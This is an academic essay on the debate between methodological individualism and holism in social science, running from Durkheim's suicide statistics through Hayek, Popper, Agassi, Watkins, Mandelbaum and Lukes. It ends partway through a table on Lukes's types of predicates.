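They also looked for hidden suicides. Counties with few recorded suicides did not have more fatal accidents, and accounting for sudden and undetermined illnesses, the kind of category van Poppel and Day suspected, did not change the estimate. The ecological fallacy does not explain the result either. In the 25 larger districts with figures by personal religion, the suicide rate in 1869 was 18.4 per 100,000 for Protestants and 6.5 for Catholics, very close to the figures Durkheim printed. The Dutch and Prussian studies cover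 different decades, and concealment may have mattered more in the Netherlands, but for Prussia, at least, the evidence favours a real difference between Protestant and Catholic suicide rates.

The higher suicide rate among Protestants is better supported than Durkheim's explanation of it. Doctrine could also explain it, since Catholics feared that suicide would keep them out of heaven, while Protestants believed that salvation depended on God's grace and not on anything they did. If doctrine were the cause, devout Protestant areas should have more suicides than lax ones, whereas if social integration were the cause, they should have fewer, because people who go to church together know one another. Among 107 almost entirely Protestant counties, Becker and Woessmann found about 3.5 fewer suicides per 100,000 where church attendance was high than where it was low. This supports Durkheim, although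 churchgoing counties may have differed in other ways.

### What a social cause would show

If weak integration raises suicide rates, one social fact causes another, as Durkheim's rule requires, but the effect may still operate entirely through individuals. In Becker and Woessmann's theory, for example, each person weighs the value of living against the value of dying. A close community makes life more valuable because other people care about the person, and makes dying less attractive because it would hurt them. In this theory, community life affects the suicide rate only by changing what individuals feel and choose.

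Durkheim's plan for the book was compatible with this. He proposed to set individuals and their motives aside while he looked for the causes of the suicide rates, and then to ask how those causes took effect in particular people. Lukes, whom Little quotes on this point, argues that social causes can have the effects they do only if individuals act and react in certain ways. Later individualists required a description of these individual-level mechanisms. The evidence on suicide therefore supports the part of Durkheim's rule about looking for social causes, but not the part against looking for causes in individual minds.

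An explanation may still need the social fact, even if every causal step runs through individuals. In *Denomination, Religious Context, and Suicide*, van Tubergen, te Grotenhuis and Ultee studied individual suicides in the Netherlands from 1936 to 1973. People were less likely to die by suicide in municipalities where a larger share of the population was religious, whatever their own denomination and even if they belonged to no church. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore face different risks because of where they lived, and describing either person alone would not explain the difference. By contrast, Becker and Woessmann found in German data from 1992 that a county's Protestant share made almost no difference to suicide risk once they accounted for a person's own religion. But they measured which churches people belonged to, not how religious the county was.

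None of these results shows whether society is a distinct kind of thing. Durkheim objected when critics accused him of treating the collective mind as a substance, and he insisted that treating social facts "as things" only meant studying them from outside, without assuming that one already understood them. Yet he also wrote that individuals fuse to form a new psychical being. Little suspects that Durkheim overstated the separation between society and individuals because he wanted sociology to be an independent science and thought it therefore needed a subject matter separate from psychology's. An explanatory holist can accept his findings about integration without believing in such a being. Suicide may be more common in a loosely knit parish because its members seldom visit one another, and a collective mind would add nothing to that explanation.

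## Hayek and Popper against social wholes, and institutional individualism

Friedrich Hayek thought that belief in a collective mind came from the wider mistake of copying the methods of physics in a field where they do not fit. He called this mistake "scientism" and attacked it in a long essay, "Scientism and the Study of Society", which the journal *Economica* published between 1942 and 1944. Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* followed in the same journal in 1944 and 1945. According to Bulle, the term "methodological individualism" became popular during this revival of the dispute. Hayek and Popper both opposed historicism, by which Popper meant the idea that social scientists should discover laws of history and use them to predict its course.

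### Starting from what people believe

In *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, the 1952 book that reprints his essay, Hayek argues that the things people act on are generally defined by what people believe about them. Cattle, cowrie shells and metal disks have no physical property in common that makes them money, but all have served as money because people treated them as money. A medicine, for a social scientist's purposes, is whatever people think will cure them. To explain why a man wears a charm, we need to know that he believes in it, not whether it works.

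Hayek's best example is an old economic "law of rent", which stated that when the price of a crop changes, the value of the land changes much more than the value of other inputs, such as labour. This is usually true, because people know of many other uses for their labour and few for a particular field. But if the crop is a fruit that only growers with a rare skill can cultivate, a fall in demand may lower their wages and leave the value of the land unchanged. To tell which case applies, an economist has to find out what other uses the people involved think they have for their labour and land, which no analysis of the soil would reveal.

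People also have beliefs about society as a whole, and Hayek wanted social scientists to treat these differently. If shoppers expect coffee to run short, they buy more of it and the price rises. The same shoppers may have a theory about rising prices, perhaps that capitalism makes sellers greedy, but that theory did not raise the price. Hayek's methodological individualism starts from the beliefs that guide people's actions and treats popular ideas about "society" or "capitalism" as amateur theories that may be wrong. This is a rule about what to accept as data, so it is more specific than the usual definition.

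The two kinds of belief are harder to keep apart than this suggests. An investor who sells shares because he thinks capitalism is about to collapse is acting on a belief about a social whole. Weber's judges and officials likewise act on an idea of the state. Hayek allows that we may have to draw the distinction differently in different contexts. But then we can't dismiss a collective concept as mere popular theory without first finding out who acts on it.

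### The footpath

Hayek's simplest example of an undesigned order is the formation of paths across wild, broken country. The first walkers each look for the easiest way through. Each of them tramples the ground a little, which makes the next person more likely to take the same route because it is now easier. Eventually nearly everybody follows a few clear tracks and ignores the other possible ways. The walkers chose their own routes deliberately, without anyone planning the tracks that resulted.

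Hayek called this kind of explanation "compositive" because it builds a complicated result from familiar elements. He took the word from Menger, who had written it above "deductive" in his copy of Schmoller's hostile review. Hayek thought that social theory studies only undesigned results, and that if people had designed all the order in society, only psychological problems would remain. He also left the explanation of people's thoughts to psychologists, whereas Weber wanted sociologists to explain people's actions as well as the results.

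The path fits Durkheim's description of a social fact surprisingly well, since it exists before a given walker arrives, and anyone who leaves it gets scratched and loses time. Hayek explains it without appealing to any collective cause. But from the second walker onwards, the explanation has to include the trampled ground as well as what walkers want. Institutions play the same role as the trampled ground in explanations of money or law.

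Someone who understands all this still cannot predict where the path will run, as the historian of economics Bruce Caldwell points out in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017). Hayek called such an account an "explanation of the principle", as opposed to one that predicts the precise result. He gives the example of the equations that economists use to describe how all the prices in an economy depend on one another. Nobody knows the numerical constants, so the equations cannot yield next year's price of wheat. They can only rule out some outcomes. The theory of the footpath likewise predicts little, but it can be refuted, because it rules out walkers continuing to spread themselves evenly over soft ground year after year.

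Hayek goes too far when he adds that the explanation of how a path forms is convincing because we know how people behave in such situations, not because anyone has watched one form. Familiarity makes the explanation a good hypothesis, but it still needs evidence, as does Weber's example of Gresham's law.

### Are wholes only constructions?

Hayek argued that social scientists need a theory of how people's actions fit together before they can identify an instance of capitalism, because nobody can see an economy. A biologist, by contrast, can recognize butterflies by sight and then ask what they have in common. The word "market", for example, once meant a gathering of sellers with wooden stalls. It now also covers dealing by telephone, and the cases share only a pattern of relations between buyers and sellers.

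Hayek concluded that social wholes are constructions of the mind. In his view, those who look for laws of how these wholes behave, as Auguste Comte did when he founded sociology, mistake a rough theory for an observed fact. Hayek thought that because they refuse to build the whole up from individual minds, they are bound to invent a super-mind instead.

Hayek's premise that we need a theory to identify social wholes is better than his conclusion that they exist only in our minds. Astronomers needed a theory to see that the sun and planets form a system, yet the solar system exists outside their minds. Hayek partly concedes this when he writes that wholes exist to the extent that the theory about how their parts are connected is correct. On that reading, a market is real if buyers and sellers are connected in the way the economist supposes, and Hayek is only warning against taking the connection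 for granted. The warning applies much better to Schmoller's "spirit of the people" than to an unemployment rate, which statisticians get by counting.

Calling social things mere constructs may backfire. The political scientist Eidlin makes this argument against Weber in *Ideal Types and the Problem of Reification*, and it also applies to Hayek. Natural scientists give up a theory when the world "kicks" against it. If no bureaucracy exists apart from the sociologist's concept of one, nothing can contradict that concept. Sociologists then come to treat the concept as the thing itself, which is the error they wanted to avoid.

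### Popper on wholes and laws of history

Popper thought that holists used the word "whole" in two senses. In the first sense, a whole is a structure, meaning the particular features that make a thing organized rather than a mere heap. A melody is a whole in this sense because it remains the same melody in a different key, even though every note changes. Popper had no objection to studying structures, but he thought it trivial to say that a whole is more than the sum of its parts, because even three apples on a plate stand in some arrangement. In the second sense, a whole is the totality of a thing's properties and of all the relations between its parts. Nobody can study a totality, however small, because any description selects only some of these properties and relations.

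Popper used this argument against planners who hoped to remake an entire society. Each new control they impose creates further social relations that they would also have to control, so they can never control all of them. The argument does not apply to a criminologist who cites the unemployment rate, which is one selected feature of a society. Durkheim's "integration" is also a whole only in this limited sense.

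Popper had two main arguments against laws of historical development. The first is that human history has happened only once. Testing a law requires further cases, and a single sequence of events, however carefully recorded, provides none. Someone who had watched one caterpillar grow, and knew of no others, would not foresee the butterfly. Historicists mistake trends, such as population growth, for laws, but a trend that has lasted for centuries can end within a decade if conditions change.

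Popper added the second argument in the preface to the book version of 1957. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what scientists will come to know, since anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history. A historicist could reply that some broad developments do not depend on particular discoveries, so the argument has less force for them. Popper himself limited the argument by accepting that economists can predict what will happen *if* certain conditions hold. One of his examples of a social law was that no country can have full employment without inflation.

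That example relates two social facts and doesn't mention individuals. Popper's case against historicism is strong, but it gives hardly any support to explanatory individualism, because a criminologist can say that unemployment raises crime without claiming that the course of history is predetermined.

### Against psychologism

John Stuart Mill held that the laws of human nature ultimately explain social phenomena. Popper called this view psychologism and argued against it in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), although many people would expect an individualist to hold it.

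Popper argued that the same motives have different results in different situations. Gorton's chapter *Popperian Situational Analysis* illustrates this with a man who wants a television and buys one. His psychology is the same in either case, but his purchase helps to push the price up if few sets are for sale, and helps to bring it down if manufacturers are waiting for enough customers to start mass production.

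Mill's defenders can answer that people also created the market, so psychology explains the situation too, one step further back. But the people who created the market acted within earlier institutions, which depended on still earlier ones. The explanation would be complete only if it reached people who had no institutions, and no such people ever existed, because our ancestors lived in groups before they were human. Mill had seen part of this difficulty when he wrote that after the first few steps, the influence of earlier generations outweighs everything else, and that no human mind could calculate the result. Popper went further and argued that people's hopes, fears and ambitions are themselves largely products of social life. He thought that if either science had to be reduced to the other, it would make more sense to reduce psychology to sociology.

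This is close to Durkheim's argument that a constant human nature cannot explain varying institutions. Marx was another influence, although Popper attacked his prophecies in the same book. Gorton (2006), in *Karl Popper and the Social Sciences*, finds that Marx helped teach Popper that psychology cannot account for society. Popper also credited Marx with opposing the "conspiracy theory of society", the idea that wars, slumps and poverty happen because powerful people want them to. Popper thought that conspirators exist but seldom get what they planned, and that the main task of social science is to trace the consequences nobody intended. He, too, compared institutions to paths, in his case the tracks animals leave in a forest.

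Popper nevertheless praised Mill for opposing collectivism. He insisted that social scientists must explain what states and social groups do through the actions of individuals, and never settle for an explanation in terms of "collectives". So he needed a way to explain social phenomena through individuals but not through psychology.

### A pedestrian crosses the road

Popper called his method situational analysis, or situational logic. In a lecture at Harvard in 1963, he illustrated it with a pedestrian named Richard who wants to cross a road. To explain how Richard moves, one describes his situation:

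- **Aim:** he wants to reach the other side.
- **Information:** he can see and hear the traffic, and he knows what the signals mean.
- **Obstacles:** cars and other pedestrians are in his way.
- **Institutions:** there are rules of the road, traffic lights and a marked crossing.

The description leaves out details irrelevant to the problem, such as whether Richard is humming Verdi or thinking about Sanskrit texts. Anybody else with his aim and information would cross in much the same way. If he has made a mistake, such as overlooking a speeding car or thinking that a red light meant "go", the model has to include both the road as it was and the road as he saw it.

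In *The Rationality Principle* (1967), Popper argues that a model of a social situation needs a law to set it in motion. He compares it with a model of lunar eclipses made from a lamp and two wooden balls. The eclipse model shows how the sun, earth and moon are arranged, and Newton's laws account for their movement. In a social model, the corresponding law is that people act appropriately to their situation. Popper calls this "an almost empty principle". The principle does not require people to be selfish, to calculate or to be open to criticism. The explanation comes almost entirely from the description of the situation.

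Popper also thought the principle was false. His counterexample is a flustered driver trying desperately to park where there are no spaces. Yet when a model fails, he recommends keeping the principle and looking for the error in the description of the situation. We already know that people do not always act appropriately, so we learn little by confirming it, but asking what Richard failed to see may tell us something new. Popper also feared that without the principle, people could build their models however they liked.

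This advice works well as long as researchers can check what somebody knew. Popper praises Winston Churchill for explaining the failure of British generals in the Second World War by their limited view of the battle, and researchers can test this explanation against letters and orders. But Popper also applies the principle to madmen and neurotics, whose actions he regards as appropriate to the situation as they see it. If the only evidence for a person's strange view of the situation is the strange action, the explanation is circular. Popper replies to the charge that his principle is empty by saying that a tautology is true, whereas his principle is false. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the driver shows only that people fail to act appropriately to the situation they are in, and he may still be acting appropriately to the situation as he sees it.

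Gorton recommends starting with the rationality principle and, when rational explanations run out, dropping it for psychological explanations such as wishful thinking or weakness of will. Gorton also points out that situational analysis cannot fully explain where people's desires and beliefs come from.

### What makes individuals special?

Hayek agreed with Weber that only individuals have motives one can understand. He compared the social scientist to a physicist who could observe the inside of atoms directly but saw very few larger objects, and who would therefore sensibly begin with atoms.

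Popper rejected this answer in *The Poverty of Historicism*. He thought that knowing ourselves helps us guess about other people, but that we have to test these guesses like any others. Some people, he remarked, cannot even imagine that anyone dislikes chocolate. In later work he called situational analysis a method of understanding, but with this method we understand an action by reconstructing the problem the person faced, and need no special insight into the person's mind.

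One argument for starting with individuals is that the rationality principle applies only to something with aims and information. If only people have these, every situational model must include people. But Popper, like Weber, mostly asserts that groups have no aims, with little argument. Economists routinely build models around a firm that is assumed to maximize profit, and this may be more than a convenient fiction if List and Pettit are right that some organized groups are agents. The rationality principle also gives no reason to leave institutions out of the model. The traffic lights matter at least as much as Richard does in explaining how he crosses the road.

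Gorton concludes that Popper's version of the doctrine is "rather trivial" and perhaps not methodological individualism. Popper's student Watkins tried to give the doctrine a stricter form, and Lukes later made the charge of triviality half of his general case against methodological individualism.

### Institutions without aims

Joseph Agassi, Popper's former research assistant, thought Popper's discovery needed a new name. In articles published in 1960 and 1975, he called it institutional individualism. *Methodological Individualism and Institutional Individualism* (Agassi, Bulle and Di Iorio, 2023) discusses the idea in an interview that also quotes Agassi's earlier work.

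Agassi traced the dispute to an assumption he thought both sides shared, that if institutions exist, they must have aims and interests of their own. Holists believe that institutions exist, so they credit them with aims. Individualists of Mill's kind are sure that only people have aims, so they conclude that only people exist. Agassi rejected the assumption, so he could say that a university is real, though not in the way a person is, and that it has no aims except those that people give it or act on in its name.

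It follows that institutions belong among the premises of a social explanation. People act under social conditions and change those conditions by acting. For example, we may explain a new pension law by what legislators wanted, given the parliament and tax system they had. We may then explain the parliament by what earlier people did within older institutions. The explanation never reaches people without institutions, and Agassi thought it a mistake to demand that it should. He saw the demand as a relic of the idea of a social contract, in which people with no institutions meet and agree to found a society.

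Ian Jarvie, another of Popper's students, applied the approach to the cargo cults of Melanesia in *The Revolution in Anthropology* (1964). Followers of these cults performed rituals and built landing places in the hope that ships or aircraft would bring them Western goods. Jarvie explained the cults by describing the followers' situation, whereas many observers had treated the cults as a kind of collective madness. The followers saw Europeans receive goods without visibly making them, they knew nothing of factories, and their traditions taught that wealth came through ritual. Given those beliefs, the cults were a reasonable attempt to obtain the goods. This explanation attributes aims only to individuals, but it also relies on colonial rule and a religious tradition.

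### Is it still individualism?

The sociologist Lars Udehn doubted that institutional individualism should be called individualism. In *The Changing Face of Methodological Individualism* (2002), he separated strong versions of the doctrine, which explain social phenomena through individuals and their interactions, from weak versions, which also use institutions or social structure in the explanation. Institutional individualism is a weak version. He objected that individualists and holists had been arguing about whether explanations may appeal to institutions, so an individualist who allows this blurs the distinction between the two positions.

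Agassi's defence is that institutional individualists still disagree with holists about whether social wholes have aims of their own. Holists, as he uses the word, believe they do, and institutional individualists deny it. This denial rules out some explanations, such as that a state went to war because the nation was seeking its destiny, where no one can say which people were seeking what. But few of today's holists explain things that way, and since Agassi puts institutions in the explanans, he is an explanatory holist who holds that only individuals have aims. In the interview, Agassi remarks that Udehn "expressed full agreement" with him, which suggests that the two differed mainly about what to call the position.

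The economist Toboso accepts Agassi's approach as a middle way between individualism and holism, and distinguishes it from situational analysis. One can include institutions in explanations without accepting Popper's rationality principle.

Bulle and Di Iorio, who interviewed Agassi, object from the other direction. They argue that no middle way was necessary, because Menger, Weber and Hayek had always allowed for institutions and only denied that these exist independently of people. Di Iorio makes the same complaint about "structural individualism", a more recent attempt to combine the two camps. They have a point about the history. In their interview, Agassi asks why Menger insisted that institutions are unintended when legislation is so common, but Menger had said that people create some institutions by law. The founders were less clear about whether institutions are real. Popper himself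 wavered. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he called even an army an abstract concept and said that only the men and women in uniform were concrete. Later he argued that institutions and traditions are real because they affect the physical world, as a traffic light does when it stops a car.

Agassi's claim about aims is also weaker than it first appears, because he allows that an institution can have an aim if people give it one. List and Pettit also think that groups get their aims from how their members organize themselves. They differ from Agassi on whether an aim that people have given to a group can become the group's own, so that it explains what the group does better than the aims of any of its members.

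## Watkins and Mandelbaum on whether explanation must end with individuals

In two papers of 1952, Watkins stated more exactly what an individualist explanation has to contain. The papers started a long controversy among philosophers. Bouvier, in *Individualism, Collective Agency and the "Micro-Macro Relation"*, also credits him with the phrase "methodological holism", the name for the opposing view.

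Watkins held that social scientists should deduce social events from principles about how the people involved behave, together with descriptions of their situations. For example, one could explain a rise in a company's share price after good news by saying that most shareholders hold out for more money when they expect larger profits, and that the news led them to expect this.

Van Bouwel points out that the talk of deduction matches a theory of explanation that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. They held that explaining an event requires general laws, but they didn't specify what those laws should be about. Watkins added the requirement that the premises be about people's situations, dispositions and beliefs. Dray (1967), in *Holism and Individualism in History and Social Science*, calls this a "material" requirement because it concerns the content of the premises.

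### Why stop with people?

Psychologists may be able to explain people's dispositions, so an individualist has to say why social scientists can end their explanations with dispositions. Watkins answered that human dispositions are familiar and easy to understand, which makes them "a natural stopping-place". For example, an explanation that appeals to shareholders' liking for profits does not need to explain why they like them.

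This is a reason of convenience, and it works better for some questions than for others. An economist who explains saving by the wish for a comfortable old age can reasonably stop there, but not if the question is why people in one country save twice as much as people in another, since the wish exists in both. Popper, too, had warned that what seems obvious to us about other people is only a guess.

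Watkins gave up deriving individualism from the fact that people create all social things, but he still counted the "invisibility" of social structures in its favour. He thought that social scientists have no direct access to a society and have to work out its structure from what they know about individuals, whereas a chemist can measure the temperature, volume and pressure of a gas without knowing anything about molecules.

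Dray reports two good replies. The first is that some social events, such as trials and parades, are as easy to observe as anything else people do. The second is that the motives Watkins wanted to start from are not directly observable either. Watkins has a better case with an unemployment rate, which statisticians can find only by asking individuals whether they have work. But how we find out a rate doesn't settle what it can explain, just as the mercury that shows a doctor a patient's temperature doesn't explain why the patient is sweating.

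### The bank teller

Maurice Mandelbaum defended the opposite view in *Societal Facts* (1955). He argued that facts about how a society is organized are as basic as facts about people's minds, and that we need both to understand what people do.

Mandelbaum's example is a bank withdrawal. In Lukes's retelling, a visiting Martian sees a man mark a piece of paper that somebody has handed him through iron bars. The Martian can follow every movement and still not understand what is happening until someone explains that the man is a bank teller certifying a withdrawal slip.

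An individualist might try to explain the scene without mentioning a bank. The simplest explanation is that one person hands over a slip and gets banknotes in return. But the Martian would then expect notes from anybody he gave a slip to, so he needs to know that the man is a teller. Defining a teller as someone who regularly pays out notes in return for slips would include a bookmaker's clerk, who pays out on betting slips. The difference is that the bank's customer has deposited money there. A deposit is more than handing money over, which people also do when they buy bread, because the depositor keeps a claim that a court will enforce. The explanation no longer uses the term "teller", but it now relies on "deposit", "claim" and "court".

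Mandelbaum compared this with a problem in the philosophy of perception. Phenomenalists wanted to translate all talk of physical objects into talk of sensations. "There is a table next door" would mean something like "anyone who went next door and looked would have sensations of a certain shape and colour". But this translation still mentions a room, and it is correct only if the light is on and the person can see. Adding those conditions brings in lamps and eyes, which are also physical objects. Similarly, an action counts as withdrawing money only under certain social conditions, and stating those conditions requires further social concepts.

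The comparison shows the problem with translating one word at a time, but leaves open whether somebody could define "teller", "deposit", "bank" and the rest together, by describing the whole pattern of what people in a banking system do and expect of one another. Dray gives a reason to doubt that this is possible. Statistical phrases, such as "he got his votes from the poor", are fairly easy to translate. But for a term like "the government", there seems to be no finite list of actions and attitudes that would count as examples, and the right examples vary between cultures.

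Mandelbaum thought that social facts depend on what people think and do but are not identical with it. He did not conclude from this that a society could exist without people. He accepted that claims about society must be partly translatable into claims about individuals, because we check claims about banks by looking at what people do. According to Dray, he wavered over whether a full translation might be possible in principle.

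Even if social concepts can't be translated into individual terms, explanations don't necessarily need social facts. Miller (1978), in *Methodological Individualism and Social Explanation*, thinks that very likely nobody can define "marriage" in purely individual terms. But an explanation of a marriage custom by people's beliefs about marriage still satisfies Watkins, because he restricted what may explain a custom, not the vocabulary of the explanation. Watkins himself said that his doctrine was about explanation rather than the definition of concepts. He did not always keep to this, and claimed, for example, that calling Jews cohesive must mean such things as that Jews usually marry Jews.

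The bank teller example shows that some questions have no good answer without social concepts. If the Martian asks what the man is doing, the answer is that he is certifying a withdrawal, and Lukes counts this as explaining an action by identifying it. If the Martian then asks why the bank failed a week later, we might answer that its depositors panicked. But the argument about translation doesn't establish whether this second answer needs any social fact besides what people believed and did.

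### Half-way and rock-bottom explanations

Watkins gave a fuller statement of his view in *Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1957). He allowed that one large-scale fact may explain another, as full employment may explain inflation, but he called this a "half-way" explanation. A "rock-bottom" explanation requires deducing the inflation from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals. For example, employers who cannot find unemployed workers might offer higher wages to attract people from other firms, and then raise prices to cover the cost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, individualists of this kind tolerate half-way explanations until a final one is available.

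The individuals in an individualist explanation can remain anonymous. The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner objected in 1956 that individualism would turn social scientists into mass producers of biographies. Watkins replied that an explanation need only refer to typical employers with typical dispositions, just as a physicist can explain the pressure of a gas without following any particular molecule. Dray notes that historians, by contrast, often have to name the people whose decisions mattered.

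Watkins modelled his demand that explanations end with individuals on the principle of mechanism, which guided physicists from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth. They tried to explain things through particles that obey simple laws. Their greatest success was explaining the motions of the solar system, which they could derive from Newton's laws and the positions, masses and momenta of the bodies in it. The analogy supports individualism as a research policy, since physicists learned a great deal by looking for mechanical explanations. It gives weaker support for requiring every explanation to be individualist, because mechanism declined when physicists began to explain things by waves and fields, and nobody could have known in advance where it would stop working.

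"Rock-bottom" also sounds more final than Watkins intended. Miller adapts Watkins's example of a tribe whose marriage customs explain its pattern of population, and whose beliefs about incest explain those customs. The explanation is then at rock bottom, but somebody can still ask where the beliefs came from, and the answer may well cite the tribe's institutions. An explanation must therefore pass through individuals but need not end with them. Later holists built an argument on this regress.

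### Crowds, exits and reasons

Watkins admitted some exceptions, including regular results that arise from unpredictable individual choices. Suppose 1,000 people, one after another, stand in the middle of a symmetrical room with an exit on each side, and about 500 leave by each. Watkins saw no point in looking for 500 hidden inclinations to turn left. This exception could be quite broad, since a suicide rate is also a fairly stable total of acts that nobody can predict one by one. An individualist can still insist that lasting differences between such rates need an explanation through individuals.

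Watkins also exempted behaviour that bypasses people's thinking, such as rioting by a panicking crowd or ecstatic singing at a revival meeting. Durkheim had used crowds to argue that people who associate produce something new. Watkins could make this exception for crowds because he thought that automatic reactions could not sustain banks, legal systems or churches, which last for generations and connect people who never meet.

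Watkins's exception for panics is odd, though. If a "disposition" is just a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, an individualist can easily explain a crowd's flight from a fire, because each person is disposed to run from heat and smoke. Miller infers that Watkins meant something narrower by "disposition", and finds it in Weber, whose *Economy and Society* Watkins regarded as the classic statement of the doctrine. On this reading, a rock-bottom explanation has to give people's own reasons for acting. Bulle, however, holds that Watkins departed from the individualism of Menger, Simmel and Weber.

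Miller thinks the narrower demand is real but too strict. In his counterexample, John is out of work and asks his grocer for credit. John sincerely says he will have a job within a month, although he has overwhelming evidence that he won't. The grocer may reasonably conclude that John believes this because he needs the credit and needs to see himself as honest. Those needs explain the belief, but they are not John's reasons for holding it.

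Marxists explain the beliefs of whole classes in a similar way, for instance when they say that capitalists think strikes are bad because this belief suits their economic interests. Watkins's rule, as Miller reads it, would exclude such hypotheses before anyone had tested them. This is a good objection to allowing only people's reasons in explanations. It is weaker against individualism in general, because John's needs are still facts about John.

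### Constraints from other people

Mandelbaum had concluded that societal facts constrain individuals from outside. In a note to the 1957 paper, Watkins said that an individualist can agree. He wrote that, apart from its physical ingredients, the social environment that frustrates a person consists of other people, with their habits, inertia, loyalties and rivalries. He denied only that irreducible laws of society or history ever frustrate anyone.

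Watkins is right that individuals do the constraining. When a bank refuses to pay a customer, it is a teller who refuses. But the teller is following a bank rule and would have paid if the rule had been different, so citing the rule may be the most informative explanation. Watkins could answer that the rule consists only of what staff and customers believe and do. That may be true, but it is a claim about what rules are made of, and he had already accepted that such claims do not entail his view of explanation.

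Gellner's main objection was about causes. He complained that individualists seem to rule out in advance that historians ever need to explain people's dispositions, though they often do. He also thought that a cause might be a complex fact that one cannot describe through the characteristics of its parts alone. According to Dray, individualists reply that when society shapes a person, other individuals do the shaping, and that a complex cause is acceptable if it results from what individuals do.

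Showing that social causes work only through people's thoughts would not help individualists much. If a depression frightens people into emptying the banks, the depression still helped cause that. Dray makes this point against Alan Donagan, who had argued that people's actions depend on how they conceive of their situation and not on the situation itself.

### Laws of society without laws of history

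Watkins also feared where holism would lead. In 1952 he wrote that holism was closely related to historicism, because a law of development presupposes a whole that develops. In 1957 he contrasted the view that human beings are the only "moving agents in history" with the view that superhuman agents or factors are at work. Mandelbaum argued in *Societal Laws* (1957) that there are more than two options.

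Mandelbaum used two distinctions to sort possible laws of society into four types. The first is between functional and directional laws. A functional law states how one factor varies with another, as Boyle's law does for the pressure and volume of a gas. "Functional" here does not mean serving a purpose. A directional law states that change over time follows a certain course. The second distinction is between abstractive laws, which are about particular features of a society, and global laws, which are about the society as a whole. The examples in the table are only illustrations, and some are surely false.

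| | Functional | Directional |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstractive** | Crime rises when unemployment rises | The division of labour always increases |
| **Global** | Every society adjusts its institutions to keep itself in balance | Every society passes through the same series of stages |

Popper's arguments against laws of history and the study of totalities count against three of Mandelbaum's four types of social law, but not against the fourth, which includes laws relating unemployment to crime. Popper's own example of a social law, which connects full employment with inflation, is also of this type. Mandelbaum could therefore reject methodological individualism without believing in historical destiny or in a society that regulates itself like an organism. Watkins may have been right that laws of development require a social whole, but such a whole could exist without them.

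The classification shows that this kind of holism is consistent, but not that there are any true laws of the abstractive-functional type, or that facts about individuals could not explain such laws if there were.

Leon Goldstein thought that social scientists should at least look for such laws. In a 1956 article, which Van Bouwel quotes, he argued that sociologists and anthropologists mostly want to know how institutions develop and change. For this, he said, they need laws about the conditions under which change occurs, regardless of who the people are. He thought individualism was incompatible with this search, and complained that individualists trace social change to conscious effort, even if that effort also has results people did not intend.

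Watkins can answer much of this. His individuals are usually anonymous, so he doesn't need to know who they are either, and he never required that anybody intended or even noticed the change. His half-way explanations also allow for social laws. He and Goldstein still disagree about whether finding such a law could ever be enough for a full explanation.

Goldstein makes a more damaging criticism later, in *The Two Theses of Methodological Individualism* (1958), where he accuses Watkins of conflating two claims. The first is that no non-human entities, such as group minds, determine what happens to people in some unexplained way. The second is that all explanations in social science must be individualistic. Few holists believed in such entities, so arguments against them do not support the second claim. Watkins's contrast between human and superhuman agents has this defect, because Mandelbaum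 did not believe in superhuman agents either.

### When is a rock-bottom explanation necessary?

The claim that every large-scale social event *has* a rock-bottom explanation doesn't require social scientists to be able to give one. Miller compares the claim to a physicist's confidence that the paths and speeds of individual molecules explain the blast of a bomb, although no one could write the explanation out. If a revolution has a rock-bottom explanation only in this sense, historians can't be at fault for failing to give it.

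Philosophers also cannot prove that such explanations exist just by defining social terms. Ernest Nagel and May Brodbeck, two philosophers of science whom Dray discusses, pointed out that deriving laws about groups from laws about individuals also requires "composition laws". These state how individuals' behaviour changes as groups get larger, and only observation can supply them, even for someone who knows exactly how people act alone and in pairs.

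A rock-bottom explanation, where available, may well improve our understanding, as the story about employers and wages adds something to the bare connection between full employment and inflation. But a half-way explanation may already answer the question. An engineer can explain that a sealed boiler burst because of the fire underneath it, without a theory of molecules. Watkins would say, fairly, that the engineer's understanding is incomplete. But Watkins's own explanations are incomplete in the same way, since he lets social scientists stop at dispositions that psychologists may be able to explain further. He needs a stronger reason than familiarity for accepting incompleteness below the level of individuals but not above it.

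By 1967, Dray thought individualists and holists were closer than they seemed. Many holists agreed that society has no ultimate constituents besides people, and some accepted individualist explanation as an ideal to strive for. They objected to deciding in advance that social scientists can always reach that ideal, and to rejecting any explanation that falls short of it.

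## Lukes's objection that the doctrine is either trivial or false

In 1968, a year after Dray found the two sides close, Lukes argued that individualists had very little left to defend. The doctrine requires social scientists to explain things by "facts about individuals". If these include facts such as someone having voted, the explanation already refers to social institutions, and the doctrine rules out almost nothing. If they don't, the doctrine rules out most of the explanations that social scientists give.

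### Claims that resemble the doctrine

Lukes first separates methodological individualism from five claims that people confuse with it. One is that society consists of people, which is true by definition. Watkins began his definition of methodological individualism with a version of this truism and went straight on to a claim about explanation, so a reader could easily think that doubting the claim about explanation meant denying the truism.

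Another claim is that statements about groups mean the same as statements about their members. Jarvie wrote that "army" is merely the plural of "soldier", so that anything we say about an army reduces to statements about its soldiers. Lukes agrees that statements about an army are true only because statements about soldiers are true. But the statements would *mean* the same only if the meaning of a statement were whatever confirms it, and he thinks this theory of meaning is crude.

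Lukes also considers the claim that only individuals are real. It can't mean that individuals are always easier to observe or understand than social phenomena, since a court's procedure may be much clearer than the criminal's motives. Nor can it mean that individuals exist independently of institutions in every respect, because there are no soldiers without armies. If it means that social phenomena are fictions, then no statement about them could be true, which Lukes calls absurd. The one remaining reading is that only facts about individuals explain anything, but this is methodological individualism itself, so it can't be an argument for the doctrine.

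The last two claims are that there are no laws of society, which a single true law would refute, and that society exists for the good of individuals, which is mostly a separate matter.

### One election and four kinds of fact

A predicate is what a sentence attributes to its subject, such as "is angry" or "voted". Lukes arranges the predicates that apply to individuals on a scale from least to most social and identifies four types. A hypothetical election in three districts of 100 voters each can illustrate the differences. The Red party wins two districts by 51 votes to 49 and loses the third by 20 to 80. With two of the three seats, it forms the government despite winning only 122 of the 300 votes.

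| Type of predicate | Lukes's examples | Explanation of the Red victory |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Genetic make-up, brain states | Certain neurons fired, and 300 hands made marks on paper |
| Psychological | Aggression, gratification, response to a stimulus | Many people were frustrated and turned against those they blamed |
| Generally social | Cooperation, power, esteem | People followed neighbours whom they respected |
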